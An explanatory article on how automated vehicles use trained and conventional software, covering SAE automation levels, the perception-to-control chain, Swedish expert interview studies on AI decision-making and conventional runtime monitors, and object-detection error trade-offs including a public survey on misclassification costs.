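# Artificial intelligence in automated vehicles: object recognition, decision-making and checks by conventional algorithms

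## Automated driving and the tasks it takes over

Automated driving is the use of hardware and software to do some or all of the work of driving a road vehicle. It ranges from cruise control that adjusts a car's speed to suit the traffic ahead, to driverless taxis. Engineers wrote the early systems largely as explicit rules and equations. A growing share of today's software is instead trained on data, mainly to recognise what is on the road but increasingly also to decide what to do next. Trained software often outperforms the rules it replaced, but it is harder to inspect, so engineers disagree about how much of the driving to give it and how to check it while the car is moving.

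"Driving" here means the dynamic driving task. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (ISO and SAE International, 2021), published jointly by the international standards body ISO and the engineers' association SAE, defines this task as everything that somebody must do in real time to operate a vehicle in traffic. It includes steering, accelerating, braking, watching for objects and events, responding to them, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing the destination. An automated driving system, or ADS, is hardware and software that can perform this entire task on a sustained basis, even if only on certain roads or in certain weather.

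### Who watches the road, and who acts when something fails

ISO and SAE sort driving automation into six levels, widely known as the SAE levels. Newcomers can understand the levels more easily by who must watch the road and who must act when something fails than by official names such as "partial", "conditional" and "high".

| Level | Who watches the road | Who acts when something fails | Example |
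|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Emergency braking, warnings |
| 1 | Driver | Driver | Adaptive cruise control |
| 2 | Driver | Driver | Steering and speed control together on a highway |
| 3 | ADS | A user who must be ready to take over | Traffic-jam driving on a motorway |
| 4 | ADS | ADS | Robotaxi in a defined part of a city |
| 5 | ADS | ADS | Driverless travel without such limits (none in service) |

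Up to Level 2, the answer to both questions is the driver, even when the driver's hands have little to do. Emergency braking is Level 0 because it intervenes only briefly and takes over no lasting part of the driving task. The levels describe the role that designers assign to a person, which may differ from what the person does. Someone who negligently ignores the road while cruise control is on is still the driver.

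At Level 3, the ADS does all the driving, so the user can stop watching but must take over when the system requests it. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *LEVELS OF AUTOMATION* gives the example of a system for slow, dense motorway traffic, which alerts the user when the traffic clears, when the motorway is about to end or when a snowstorm begins. Under the ISO and SAE definitions, the ADS can keep driving for at least several seconds after such a request. In the role table that Simmons & Simmons' *Level of Driving Automation* reproduces, the user must also respond to evident vehicle failures, such as a burst tyre, and decide whether and how to stop the vehicle.

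At Level 4, the passengers' safety no longer depends on anyone in the car taking over. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* distinguishes trips on which you must drive if prompted in order to stay safe from those on which you must do so in order to reach your destination. A Level 4 car that meets conditions it cannot handle may strand its passengers, but it has to get them to a safe stop first.

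Three terms follow from this. The *fallback* is whatever takes over when a component fails, when the vehicle leaves the conditions it can handle or, in systems that check themselves, when a check rejects an output. At Level 3 it is a person and at Level 4 it is the ADS. The *minimal risk condition* is the state the fallback aims for when the trip cannot go on, which ISO and SAE define as "a stable, stopped condition". In their example, a driverless vehicle in a city centre suffers a failure, turns on its hazard lights, parks on the shoulder and summons help. But stopping dead in the current lane can qualify too, depending on the failure, so "minimal" is a generous word. (Regulators' vocabulary is still moving. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* lists a draft amendment to a UN text that would replace "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition".)

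The *operational design domain* is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which an ADS is designed to work. It is the only difference between Levels 4 and 5, so a buyer or regulator learns little from "Level 4" alone. A shuttle that circles a closed campus and a taxi that crosses San Francisco can both be Level 4. The levels apply to whichever feature is on, not to the car itself, so the same car could drive at Level 2 on the motorway and park itself at Level 4.

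### A pedestrian steps out from behind a van

Suppose an ADS is driving at 50 km/h along a city street when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked delivery van. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical way of handling such an event as a chain of sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control.

Sensing collects the raw data. Cameras record images, lidar measures distances by timing the echoes of laser pulses, and radar measures distance and speed. Some designs do without lidar. Satellite positioning and wheel sensors help the software place the car on a map, often a very detailed one. At this point none of the sensors detects the pedestrian, because the van is in the way, and the camera images show a van and an empty lane.

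Perception turns the data into a description of the road, the objects on it and their motion. At first the description contains a stationary van with free space beside it. Then a head and a shoulder appear from behind the van, and the software should add a pedestrian 15 metres ahead, moving into the lane at walking pace. The software needs slightly longer to determine the pedestrian's speed than their position, because it has to compare several measurements over time.

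Prediction extends the description a few seconds into the future. The pedestrian may keep walking, freeze or jump back. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* that nobody can forecast this with certainty, because the software cannot observe other people's goals and decisions. Many current predictors therefore produce several possible futures instead of one.

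The planner is the software that chooses the vehicle's path and speed. Its output is a trajectory, a path with a time attached to each point. Here it might choose hard braking in the lane, or braking and swerving if the next lane is clear. Control then converts the trajectory into brake force and steering angle, and keeps correcting them as the car responds.

The car's behaviour before the pedestrian appeared may matter more than any of this. Ullrich and colleagues compare two scenes in which perception detects much the same free space ahead. In the first, a highway has a queue in the right-hand lane, and a car can reasonably use the open lane. In the second, a school bus is waiting on the left, there is a school on the right, and lessons have just ended, so children may cross between the parked vehicles. Driving at the legal speed could be far too fast there. Choosing a safe speed requires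 some understanding of the scene, and Ullrich and colleagues judge that human drivers are still better at this, including at considering details such as whether it is a school holiday.

### Trained software and written rules

Engineers can build most links of this chain in either of two ways.

A *learned component* is software whose behaviour comes from training on data, usually a neural network. To build a pedestrian detector, for example, engineers gather a large number of street images in which people have drawn a box around every pedestrian. The untrained network produces useless boxes. A training procedure repeatedly compares the network's boxes with the human ones and adjusts the network's parameters, often millions of them, to reduce the error. The trained network can then draw boxes on new images and give each box a score for how strongly its contents match "pedestrian". Engineers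 never specify what a pedestrian looks like, and the parameters don't contain a description that a person could simply read.

A *conventional algorithm* is software whose rules or equations engineers wrote explicitly. The distance a car needs to stop is about as simple as these get:

*d* = *v* × *t* + *v*² / (2*a*)

Here *v* is the speed, *t* is the delay before the brakes act and *a* is the deceleration. This example assumes a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road. At 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, the car covers 6.9 metres before braking and 13.8 metres while braking, 20.7 in all. It would hit the pedestrian 15 metres away at about 32 km/h. At 30 km/h it needs only about 9 metres to stop, so slowing down beside the van can prevent the collision.

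Anyone can check that arithmetic and work out in advance what the equation will give for any input. But the perception system has to detect the pedestrian and supply the 15 metres, and the deceleration is an assumption about tyres and road surface. If a wet road allows only 4 metres per second squared, the stopping distance from 50 km/h grows to 31 metres.

Real vehicles mix the two kinds of software. The International Transport Forum's *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025) lists neural networks, Kalman filters and behaviour trees among the techniques in use. Kalman filters are equations that turn noisy measurements into a steady estimate of position and speed, and behaviour trees lay out decisions as a branching diagram. The Forum, an intergovernmental body for transport policy, says the techniques that cope best with large and messy data tend to be the hardest to explain. It still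 sees a use for hand-coded logic for rules the vehicle must obey.

A *modular* system handles perception, prediction, planning and control in separate components, with a defined output passing from each to the next. Such systems may contain a lot of learned software, so the label "rule-based", which people often give them, is misleading. *Expected impact of the deployment of Automated Vehicles in the EU* (Botsch and Huber, 2026), a study for the European Parliament, describes how deep neural networks displaced hand-engineered vision software inside modular systems.

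An *end-to-end model* is a learned component that engineers train as one whole, from sensor data to a trajectory or control commands. For the pedestrian behind the van, it takes in camera images and outputs a braking command. Botsch and Huber date the first neural network to control a vehicle this way to 1989. Nebot and Berrio Perez say the approach has revived because carmakers can now train on millions of hours of driving from their fleets. They see it as a way to handle the "long tail" of rare situations, for which engineers would otherwise have to write rules one at a time. A model trained as a whole can also learn to keep details that improve the driving, such as the direction of a pedestrian's gaze, which a detector discards if it passes on only "pedestrian, 15 metres".

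If a car with a modular system fails to brake for a pedestrian, engineers can check whether the perception output included the pedestrian. An end-to-end model may have no such output to check. Botsch and Huber consider it nearly impossible to trace a failure in such a model to a single cause, which makes it hard to meet ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for the safety of electronic systems. This is probably too pessimistic for some designs. In one that Nebot and Berrio Perez illustrate, engineers keep recognisable perception, prediction and planning parts and train them together, which should leave intermediate outputs to inspect.

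### Who rides without a driver in late 2026

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent Alphabet, runs the largest driverless service in the United States, which operates at Level 4. In March 2026 the company announced 500,000 paid rides a week in ten US cities, up from 50,000 in May 2024, according to Liberal.gr's *Waymo*. On 1 September it opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing its total to 14 cities by Holt's (2026) count in *Waymo robotaxi rides are now open to the public*. In late October it was adding nearly 250 square miles of coverage across five areas, according to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026).

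The best figures come from California, where companies must report to the state. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, counts 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September, about 357,000 a week. Driverless rides can still involve people. The same filings show that Waymo's remote staff helped stopped cars 161,824 times from July to September, roughly four times per hundred rides. Operational design domains can also shrink. Waymo took its cars off freeways for more than two months and began to return them at the end of July.

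In China, Baidu's Apollo Go had spread to more than 22 cities and logged over 240 million kilometres by the time Botsch and Huber wrote. Tesla began a robotaxi pilot in Austin in June 2025 with a safety driver in the passenger seat, and as of March 2026 the company still lacked the permits for fully driverless service in California. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a UN forum adopted the first global rules for ADS in June 2026, which require the systems to drive at least as well as a competent human.

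Most cars sold to private buyers are at Level 2 or below. European rules allow Level 3 driving on motorways at up to 130 km/h, but Botsch and Huber report that BMW and Mercedes-Benz are returning their focus to Level 2, perhaps because Level 3 is expensive and works in too few situations to attract buyers. China issued its first Level 3 permits in late 2025, for two car models on designated roads in Chongqing and Beijing.

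Level 2 systems have become far more capable. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) can steer, brake and handle junctions all the way to a chosen address, and several other manufacturers planned similar products from 2026. The industry calls these systems "L2++", a label that is not in the standard. Nebot and Berrio Perez write at one point that such a car performs 100% of the dynamic driving task. This is wrong by the ISO and SAE definitions, because the task includes watching the road, which the driver still has to do.

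## What automotive experts say AI should do

When people in the car industry say that automated vehicles need AI, they may mean any of four things. They may mean that only trained software can reliably recognise a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van, or that trained software should also choose between braking and swerving. Some add that a conventional algorithm, such as the stopping-distance equation, should be able to overrule that choice. Some conclude that nobody needs to sit behind the wheel. An engineer can accept one of these claims without the rest. For example, she might trust a neural network to find pedestrians but still want written rules for the braking, a driver ready to take over, or both.

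Experts broadly agree about recognition. Their views on the other claims are harder to establish, partly because researchers have rarely asked about them directly.

### Who the experts are

Most of the evidence comes from interviews in which engineers describe the difficulties of their work. *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, 2023) covers training data and runtime monitors, which are programs that watch a learned component while it runs. *Challenges in Specifying Safety-Critical Systems with AI-Components* (Malleswaran and Dinakaran, 2022), a master's thesis written with help from Veoneer, a supplier of driver-assistance systems, describes the same interviews more fully. For *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development* (2026), Saeeda and Abraham asked how the requirements for perception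 systems change during development. Song, Engström and Runeson (2023) asked companies how they find the traffic scenarios most worth testing, and another team in Sweden interviewed 19 perception specialists about requirements, quality and software engineering. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) came instead from a workshop of academics on cybersecurity, transparency, robustness and fairness.

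| Group | When | Who took part | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 19 perception specialists | December 2021 to April 2022 | Staff of five companies | Seven group interviews of 1.5 to 2 hours |
| Heyn and colleagues | By May 2022 | Ten interviewees, two of them academics; five companies | Interviews of 60 to 90 minutes |
| Song and colleagues | Published in 2023 | 13 people from seven companies | Ten interviews |
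| *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* | Published in 2024 | 21 academics | Online workshop, then a smaller group |
| Saeeda and Abraham | March to June 2025 | 13 practitioners and three researchers | 16 interviews of about an hour |

None of these researchers set out to ask whether AI should do a particular job. Engineers touched on the question while explaining why requirements go out of date, or why nobody can say how much rain a training set should contain. The academics assumed the vehicle would use AI, worked out how it affects each layer of the software, and called for new ways to test it. So it would be a mistake to count these remarks as opinions for or against giving AI a particular job.

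The interviewees also came from a small pool, because all four teams worked in Sweden and recruited largely from its car industry. Heyn and colleagues gave companies a list of roles and relied on contacts there to suggest suitable people. The team that spoke to the 19 specialists sent out open calls, approached people it knew and asked interviewees for further names. Since most of the interviewees are anonymous, readers cannot tell whether the same engineer appears in more than one sample.

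Saeeda and Abraham report that their practitioners came from 13 companies, but their list of interviewees names only 11. They appear to have counted practitioners instead of companies, since Volvo and Zenseact each supplied two people. Their analysis was more careful. Two researchers independently sorted the interview passages into themes and reached an agreement score of 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. In *Thirty-One Challenges in Testing Automated Vehicles*, which draws on interviews with 13 experts, the first author did the analysis alone. But even a high agreement score only shows that two researchers understood the engineers in the same way, and the engineers could still be wrong.

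### Trained software for perception

Experts support AI most firmly for object recognition. Reinhard Stolle, an expert at the German research organisation Fraunhofer, explains in its *Interview with Reinhard Stolle* that software could judge the content of images with only limited reliability until about 2012, when AlexNet, a neural network for processing images, greatly improved performance. Engineers now use such models to detect people on the road. Ullrich and colleagues say the gain in accuracy over traditional methods is large enough to justify the research into learned ones.

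The engineers Saeeda and Abraham interviewed described a shift from rule-based logic to AI for perception and prediction. Their agreement is limited evidence that AI is needed, because Saeeda and Abraham recruited people who work on AI perception, few of whom were likely to call it unnecessary. The accuracy comparisons are better evidence because researchers often run them on public datasets, which lets others repeat them.

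AI is also necessary for fewer tasks than the word "necessary" suggests. Cameras need trained software to tell a pedestrian from a postbox, but a lidar can detect something solid 15 metres ahead without a neural network. The 19 specialists worked on systems that combine learned models with traditional signal processing. One described running different algorithms on different sensors in parallel, so that they would be very unlikely to all miss the same pedestrian. No single component in such a design has to be nearly perfect, so engineers can set a realistic target for each one.

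Nobody in these samples wanted to remove learned software from perception, though several doubted that they could specify or control it well enough. One of the 19 warned that a slight error in a learned component may degrade the whole system completely. Six of the people Heyn and colleagues interviewed complained that nobody had specified how varied the training data should be, or how to tell when the data were complete. One asked how much of the data should show darkness, rain or snow. Another had instructions to collect data "under varying weather conditions" and did not know what this meant. Engineers can therefore agree that perception needs AI but still lack an agreed way to decide when a particular network is good enough.

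### Letting AI decide

Developers already hoped in 2018 that AI would make the decisions too. Billington (2018), in *The role of artificial intelligence in autonomous vehicle development*, reported that they hoped to avoid writing code for every possible situation, and that AI systems would eventually make their own decisions about every manoeuvre. One of the 19 specialists also said that engineers could never capture the behaviour of an autonomous vehicle in a list of requirements.

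When experts say that AI is spreading into decision-making, they may mean prediction. Ullrich and colleagues write that researchers increasingly apply AI to planning, but specify that they mean predicting what other road users will do. Predicting that a pedestrian will keep walking is different from choosing to swerve. The most explicit remark about AI's role that Saeeda and Abraham quote comes from a researcher at a Swedish institute, who gives AI a key role in detection, recognition, tracking and prediction but does not mention choosing a trajectory.

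Saeeda and Abraham report that interviewees repeatedly pointed to a move towards end-to-end designs built on transformers, a type of neural network. This would be good evidence that experts support letting AI decide, but the quotation they give for it is weak. It comes from a chief executive who wants to leave "drive-by-wire" architectures behind and have decisions depend on the situation. Drive-by-wire normally means electronic signals replace mechanical links to the steering and brakes, and a car can have it whether rules or a neural network choose the path. Other interviewees may have said something clearer.

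One of Malleswaran and Dinakaran's interviewees gave a more direct endorsement. The interviewee wanted an AI component to be able to slow the car or change its strategy, because an automated system can no longer rely on the driver. This was one person's view, and it came up in a conversation about monitors.

Experts who consider how automated vehicles should make decisions tend to set conditions on what the vehicle may do. *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) uses expert interviews to propose a framework in which safety has priority. The vehicle may act pragmatically where strict obedience to the law would undermine important values, but only within limits and with a justification. A plausible example is a car that crosses a solid line to give a cyclist more room. Engineers could try to build this with trained software,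 written rules or a mixture. But the demand for a justification probably favours writing down at least the exceptions, because a company can then point to the rule the car applied.

Some experts support letting AI make decisions, but the clearest statements of this view come from a few individuals. Most of the remaining support concerns prediction.

### A conventional backup

Several of the people Heyn and colleagues interviewed work on systems that already have something like a conventional backup. Heyn and colleagues report that companies often ensure safety through monitors that contain no machine learning. The reason they give is that safety standards do not suit software that uses machine learning.

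ISO 26262 sets acceptable rates of hardware faults per hour. For software, it requires a careful development process but sets no failure rates. This approach suits written code better than a neural network, which may fail on some fraction of images even if its development process was faultless. Five of the ten interviewees said that the standards used at their companies gave no suitable guidance for developing learned models. A company can avoid this problem by assigning the safety requirement to a conventional monitor, which the standard does suit, and treating the network as ordinary software. It must then prevent the network from interfering with the monitor, for instance by protecting the monitor's memory. The standard therefore gives companies a reason to use a monitor even if the network needs no checking.

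One interviewee objected that companies had moved safety from the model to the monitor, when the two together should provide it. Heyn and colleagues agree, and recommend dividing the safety requirements between the model and the monitor. They expect this to make the monitor faster and reduce the computing power it needs. The model would then have to meet safety requirements of its own, and its training data might have to as well.

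Another interviewee pointed out what a second opinion costs. It lowers the true positive rate, which is the share of real objects that the system detects. Malleswaran and Dinakaran explain that a monitor has to be much smaller than the network for economic reasons, so it performs less well. To see the effect, suppose that the network detects 98 pedestrians out of 100, that the monitor detects 90, and that their misses are unrelated. If the car brakes only when both detect a pedestrian, it will brake for about 88 of the 100:

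0.98 × 0.90 = 0.882

If the vehicle brakes when either system detects a pedestrian, it will miss only about one pedestrian in 500, but it will also brake for both systems' false alarms. The interviewee still considered the second opinion good for safety. If both systems must agree before the vehicle brakes, that benefit would have to come from fewer needless emergency stops.

A researcher in the same interviews said that a very strict monitor can leave the driver without automatic emergency braking for much of the time, because the usual safe state after a critical fault is to make the function unavailable. An interviewee also said that the system might have to trigger the brakes within 20 milliseconds if a large obstacle suddenly appears.

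Interviewees disagreed about what a monitor is for. Some wanted it to check whether sensor noise stays within expected limits. Others would use it to find weak spots in the system or to gather unusual scenes for training the next version, neither of which would stop a car from acting on a mistake. One interviewee had not got far enough with monitoring to have any metrics for it. Counting every engineer who favours "monitoring" as a supporter of conventional sanity checks would therefore overestimate support for those checks.

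The 19 specialists favoured redundancy, and wanted the redundant parts to use different methods and ideally different data. A second neural network, trained separately and connected to another sensor, could satisfy them. One specialist pointed out that a company could add so many redundant computers and sensors that the battery would last only a few minutes.

*Automated Driving Isn't Magic and Shouldn't Be Treated as Such*, from the consultancy Guidehouse Insights, argues that AI models do not understand what they perceive and will inevitably err, so developers must back them up with deterministic rules, which always give the same output for the same input. One such rule would keep tracking an object after it disappears from view. The claim about understanding is open to dispute, but if a system sometimes makes dangerous mistakes, there is a case for limiting their consequences whether or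 not it understands anything. The argument also needs a reason to think the rules would catch those mistakes, and AI's lack of understanding does not provide one.

Saeeda and Abraham's more recent interviews do little to settle this question. They sort the changing requirements that engineers described into 18 kinds, from better sensors to cybersecurity. None of these is a conventional backup. But they had asked about requirements that change, and an engineer whose system had long included such a backup would have had little reason to mention it.

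### Taking the human out

The interviews provide the least evidence on this claim. It is also the vaguest claim, because "the human" could mean a driver who watches the road, a test driver or someone in a remote operations centre. An expert may want to keep only one of them.

Ullrich and colleagues write that better accuracy makes a vehicle safer, but that unvalidated methods carry a greater risk of catastrophe once humans are no longer in the loop. Their example is traffic-sign recognition. In many cars, a neural network reads the sign and a display shows it to the driver, who decides how to respond. If the network misreads a 30 sign as an 80, an attentive driver will probably notice. In a car without a driver, the same error could set the speed. A network's good performance in an assistance system is therefore limited evidence that it will be safe on its own.

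One of the 19 specialists was openly sceptical. This person said that cars will meet situations nobody could have predicted, and that each car would have to handle them better than a human driver. In the specialist's view, humans are very good at such cases and neural networks would not be. The opinion dates from 2021 or 2022. Driverless services have grown a great deal since then, and researchers can now use crash records to test part of the claim.

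Arguments for driverless cars are often about comfort. An engineer at Volvo told Saeeda and Abraham that people want to focus less on driving when they travel. That may well be true, and it explains why companies want to sell such cars, but it doesn't show whether the cars are safe without a driver.

*Work with AI and Work for AI* (2023) draws on interviews with 26 safety drivers, who supervise automated vehicles during road tests. They described how they cope with defective algorithms and how risks that build up earlier in the industry are passed on to them. This may be a reason to keep a person in the car, since the drivers were dealing with real faults. But the paper also describes companies using people to compensate for immature software, which is a poor permanent arrangement. Safety drivers have a stake in the question, because their jobs last only as long as the cars need supervision.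 Still, this is the largest sample in any of these interview studies, and the drivers have seen the software fail in traffic.

Some academic critics want human control of automated vehicles but don't necessarily want a driver. In *A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles* (2025), researchers at Delft University of Technology treat the lack of such control as a pressing issue for deployment and regulation. Philosophers use "meaningful human control" to mean that a system should respond to relevant human reasons and that some person should be properly answerable for what it does. A company might meet that standard with nobody in the driver's seat, and having a driver might not be enough if that driver is bored.

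Engineers cannot settle all of this. In *Barriers to autonomous vehicles adoption in Europe*, de Leo and Miragliotta attribute the slow spread of these vehicles to a combination of technological, regulatory, economic and social obstacles. A perception specialist has no special authority on what risk the public should accept or who should pay after a crash.

### Employers, suppliers and the age of the answers

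The 19 specialists interviewed work for companies with commercial interests and confidential information, which affects what they can say. For example, they could not disclose their companies' performance targets. One wondered whether finding 99% of the objects in the images was enough. Outsiders would learn more from the actual targets than from general remarks about the importance of safety.

Commercial secrecy can also be mistaken for an inherent property of AI. One interviewee complained to Heyn and colleagues that the neural network was a black box, and that after an error nobody could tell whether classification, planning or execution had failed. The same person later explained that the supplier did not want to reveal the details. Part of the problem was therefore the contract, which a carmaker can renegotiate, so Heyn and colleagues recommend less restrictive protection of intellectual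 property. An open network would still be hard to interpret, but engineers could examine its internal states.

Heyn and colleagues quote that interviewee unusually often. Of the eight quotations in their findings on monitors, they credit five to this one person, a developer and test engineer. Malleswaran and Dinakaran attribute one of the five, the remark about the true positive rate, to a principal engineer instead, perhaps because somebody mixed up the labels. The attribution matters little for the substance, but with ten interviewees, one vivid speaker can easily shape readers' impressions.

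Group interviews have a different weakness, which is that they can hide disagreement. The team that interviewed the 19 specialists noticed that opinions within each group were rather harmonious, and assumed that an individual's opinion often reflected the group's. That may be right, but junior engineers may also not have wanted to contradict a senior colleague from their own company during a two-hour interview.

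The most serious problem with the interviews is probably their age. They took place in 2021 and 2022, when engineers mostly thought of an automated vehicle as a chain of separate components. The specialist who wanted several detectors in parallel was dividing up the task of detecting pedestrians. An end-to-end model may have no separate detector to duplicate and no list of objects for a monitor to check. The complaints about opacity also apply to such a model and are probably more serious there, but the advice to give each component its own target would need rethinking.

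Saeeda and Abraham's interviews are recent enough to include people who work with the newer designs. Their interviewees worried less about any single mistake than about how quickly the software changes, since companies retrain a model before anyone has finished updating the requirements and tests for the previous version. A machine-learning engineer at Cruise, the robotaxi company, said that a new version is acceptable even if it does worse at something, as long as a more important improvement elsewhere justifies it. This is a sensible way to develop a model, but it makes the checks harder to design, because a check that suits one version's weaknesses may not suit the next version's.

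## Object recognition

Object recognition is the task that experts most readily give to trained software, because it is very hard to write rules for it by hand. A camera delivers each image as a grid of numbers, usually a million or more pixels with three colour values each, and an engineer has to express any rule for recognising a pedestrian in those numbers. A rule that describes a head above a torso above two legs would miss someone in a long coat or a wheelchair, or someone whose head and shoulder are just emerging from behind a van. A looser rule would also accept postboxes and the people on advertising posters. The engineer can add exceptions, but the difficulties combine (a long coat, in rain, at night, half hidden) in far more ways than anyone could cover.

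Before deep neural networks took over, engineers wrote filters that measured the direction of edges in small patches of an image, then usually trained a simple classifier on the results. Even these older detectors were therefore seldom based purely on rules. In a deep network, training produces the filters as well. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) notes a drawback of this, which is that engineers can't directly apply the methods they use to analyse explicit models. Nobody has proved that adequate rules are impossible, but trained networks did much better than the rules people tried to write.

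### From pixels to a labelled box

A trained detector processes an image in layers. The early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges and patches of colour. Later layers combine these into larger patterns, called features. Some features look like a wheel or a leg, but many don't look like anything familiar. The detector uses the features to compute a score for each class on a fixed list (pedestrian, car, bus and so on), the position and size of a box around the object, and a confidence between 0 and 1.

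*How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (Mahin, Das and colleagues, 2026) compares three families of detectors that produce bounding boxes in different ways. YOLO detectors produce all their boxes and classes in a single pass, which makes them fast. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that may contain an object, then classifies each one. DETR uses a transformer to relate every part of the image to every other part.

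Researchers commonly count a box as correct if the area it shares with the human-drawn box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. Two boxes of equal size just meet this threshold when one is shifted sideways by a third of its width, so a "correct" box around a pedestrian 60 centimetres wide can be 20 centimetres off. A box in a camera image also doesn't show how far away the object is, so the software has to get the distance from another sensor or estimate it from the scene.

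Semantic segmentation networks assign a class to every pixel instead of drawing boxes around objects. Other networks divide the space around the car into small cells and estimate which of them are occupied, so the car can avoid a mattress or an overturned trailer without identifying it. The class still matters for predicting movement, since a pedestrian is more likely to move than a mattress.

Training does not guarantee that a detection with a confidence of 0.8 has an 80% chance of being right. To check, researchers collect all the boxes that a detector scored at about 0.8 and count how many are correct. If only 60% are, the detector is overconfident. Mahin and colleagues averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy over the whole range of scores and found that the YOLO detectors had the smallest gaps.

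### Tracking and combining sensors

Software called a tracker links detections over time, often with a Kalman filter, to estimate how fast someone is walking. Suppose the tracker places a pedestrian 2 metres from the car's path, approaching it at 1.4 metres per second. It predicts that the pedestrian will be 1.86 metres from the path a tenth of a second later. If the new detection gives 1.80 metres, the filter estimates a distance between the two, closer to whichever it treats as more certain, and corrects the speed as well. The tracker must also match new detections to existing tracks. If it wrongly starts a new track, it loses the speed estimate.

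Sensor fusion combines data from cameras, lidar and radar. Cameras are best for identifying objects, lidar is best for locating them, and radar works well in fog. Companies disagree about whether a car needs all three. The software can merge the raw data before detecting objects, or detect objects with each sensor and then merge the results.

After a fatal crash, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined a test car that Uber operated in 2018. Its *Vehicle Automation Report* describes a car with a lidar with a range of over 100 metres, eight radars that reached up to 180 metres, and cameras facing in every direction. The software used all three kinds of sensor to classify objects. It prioritised some tracking methods over others and took account of how recent each observation was.

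Conventional algorithms still handle many of the steps in object recognition. They convert laser echoes and radar signals into distances, match detections to tracks and run the Kalman filter. In many detectors they also delete duplicate boxes around the same object. Trained neural networks extract the features and produce the classes, boxes and confidence scores. Sensor fusion can be conventional or learned, and some newer systems also learn tracking.

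### Kinds of error and the confidence threshold

Perception can go wrong in four basic ways:

- **Missed object:** a real object is absent from the output, so the planner has nothing to brake for.
- **False object:** the output contains something that isn't there, such as a pedestrian who is really a picture on a bus. The car may brake hard for no reason, and the car behind may hit it.
- **Wrong class:** the object is real but has the wrong label. Calling a bus a truck is usually harmless, but calling a pedestrian a vehicle can lead to a wrong prediction of their path.
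- **Wrong position or speed:** the label may be right, but a person who is crossing appears to be standing still, or seems further away than they are.

Engineers can trade missed objects against false ones by changing the confidence threshold, the score below which the software discards a detection. Suppose that a set of test images contains 100 pedestrians, and that a detector gives these results:

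| Threshold | Pedestrians found | Missed | False pedestrians | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 80 | 20 | 2 | 80% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 92 | 8 | 10 | 92% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 98 | 2 | 60 | 98% | 62% |

Recall is another name for the true positive rate, and precision is the share of detections that are real pedestrians. All three rows use the same network. Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.2 reduces missed pedestrians from 20 to 2 but increases false detections from 2 to 60.

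A tracker can remove some of the false pedestrian detections by waiting until an object has appeared in several images in a row, but this delays the reaction to real pedestrians. If the camera records ten images a second and the software requires three detections, it reacts a fifth of a second after the first detection. A car at 50 km/h travels 2.8 metres in that time.

### What the public thinks each mistake should cost

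Choosing a threshold means deciding how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid missing one person. Engineers usually make this choice, sometimes without noticing that it is an ethical one. In *What Should AI See?*, Chan, Dardashti and colleagues (2022) asked the public about this choice.

They studied semantic segmentation, in which the network gives each pixel a probability for every class. The software then normally picks the most probable class. If a patch is 51% likely to be road and 49% likely to be a human, it becomes road. Chan and colleagues point out that this rule treats all confusions as equally bad. Their alternative is to pick the class with the lowest expected cost:

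*C*(*k*) = Σ *c*(*k*, *y*) × *p*(*y*)

Here *p*(*y*) is the probability that the true class is *y*, *c*(*k*, *y*) is the cost of answering *k* when the truth is *y*, and the sum runs over all classes. In the paper's example, the network gives "street" 60% and "dog" 40%, and mistaking a dog for street is twice as bad as the reverse. Answering "street" has an expected cost of 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, and answering "dog" has an expected cost of 1 × 0.6 = 0.6, so the software answers "dog". With two classes, this is the same as lowering the threshold for "dog" from one half to one third.

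Between June 2019 and November 2020, 520 people gave 5,045 answers in an online survey. Each question showed a photograph of a European street with one object highlighted. Participants used sliders to rate how bad it would be for a self-driving car to mistake the object for each of five other types of thing, from no worse than confusing a car with a bus to a million times worse. The survey randomly assigned participants to imagine themselves as passengers in the car or as road users outside it.

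People who imagined being outside the vehicle considered mistaking a human for drivable road about 320,000 times worse than confusing a car with a bus, while those who imagined being passengers considered it about 55,000 times worse. Women also considered this mistake much worse than men did.

Chan and colleagues then applied the costs to an existing network without retraining it. With the average costs of all participants, recall for humans rose from 91.8% to 94.3%, while precision fell from 88.2% to 85.5%. These percentages refer to pixels. To estimate the effect on people, Chan and colleagues counted someone as overlooked if the network labelled no more than half of their pixels "human". Within 46.5 metres, which they took as the braking distance at 50 km/h, the standard rule overlooked 745 people and the passengers' costs overlooked 534. (They give the total number of people in this zone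 as 2,394, but their percentages imply about 3,950, so the share overlooked is uncertain.)

The improvement was smaller close to the car. Within 20.6 metres, the number of people overlooked fell from 90 to 77 out of 817. A late detection would matter most for these people, because the stopping equation gave almost exactly this distance for hard braking from 50 km/h on a dry road.

Surprisingly, the groups that set the highest penalty for overlooking a human caused the network to overlook more people than the other groups did. They had also set high penalties for the opposite mistake, labelling something else as human, and the two partly cancelled out. Only the ratios between penalties affect the result, so multiplying them all by ten changes nothing. Participants could hardly have foreseen this, and many already found the survey difficult. Chan and colleagues suggest that future surveys show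 participants how many pedestrians their answers would cause the network to miss. That seems essential if anyone wants to use such answers to design a car.

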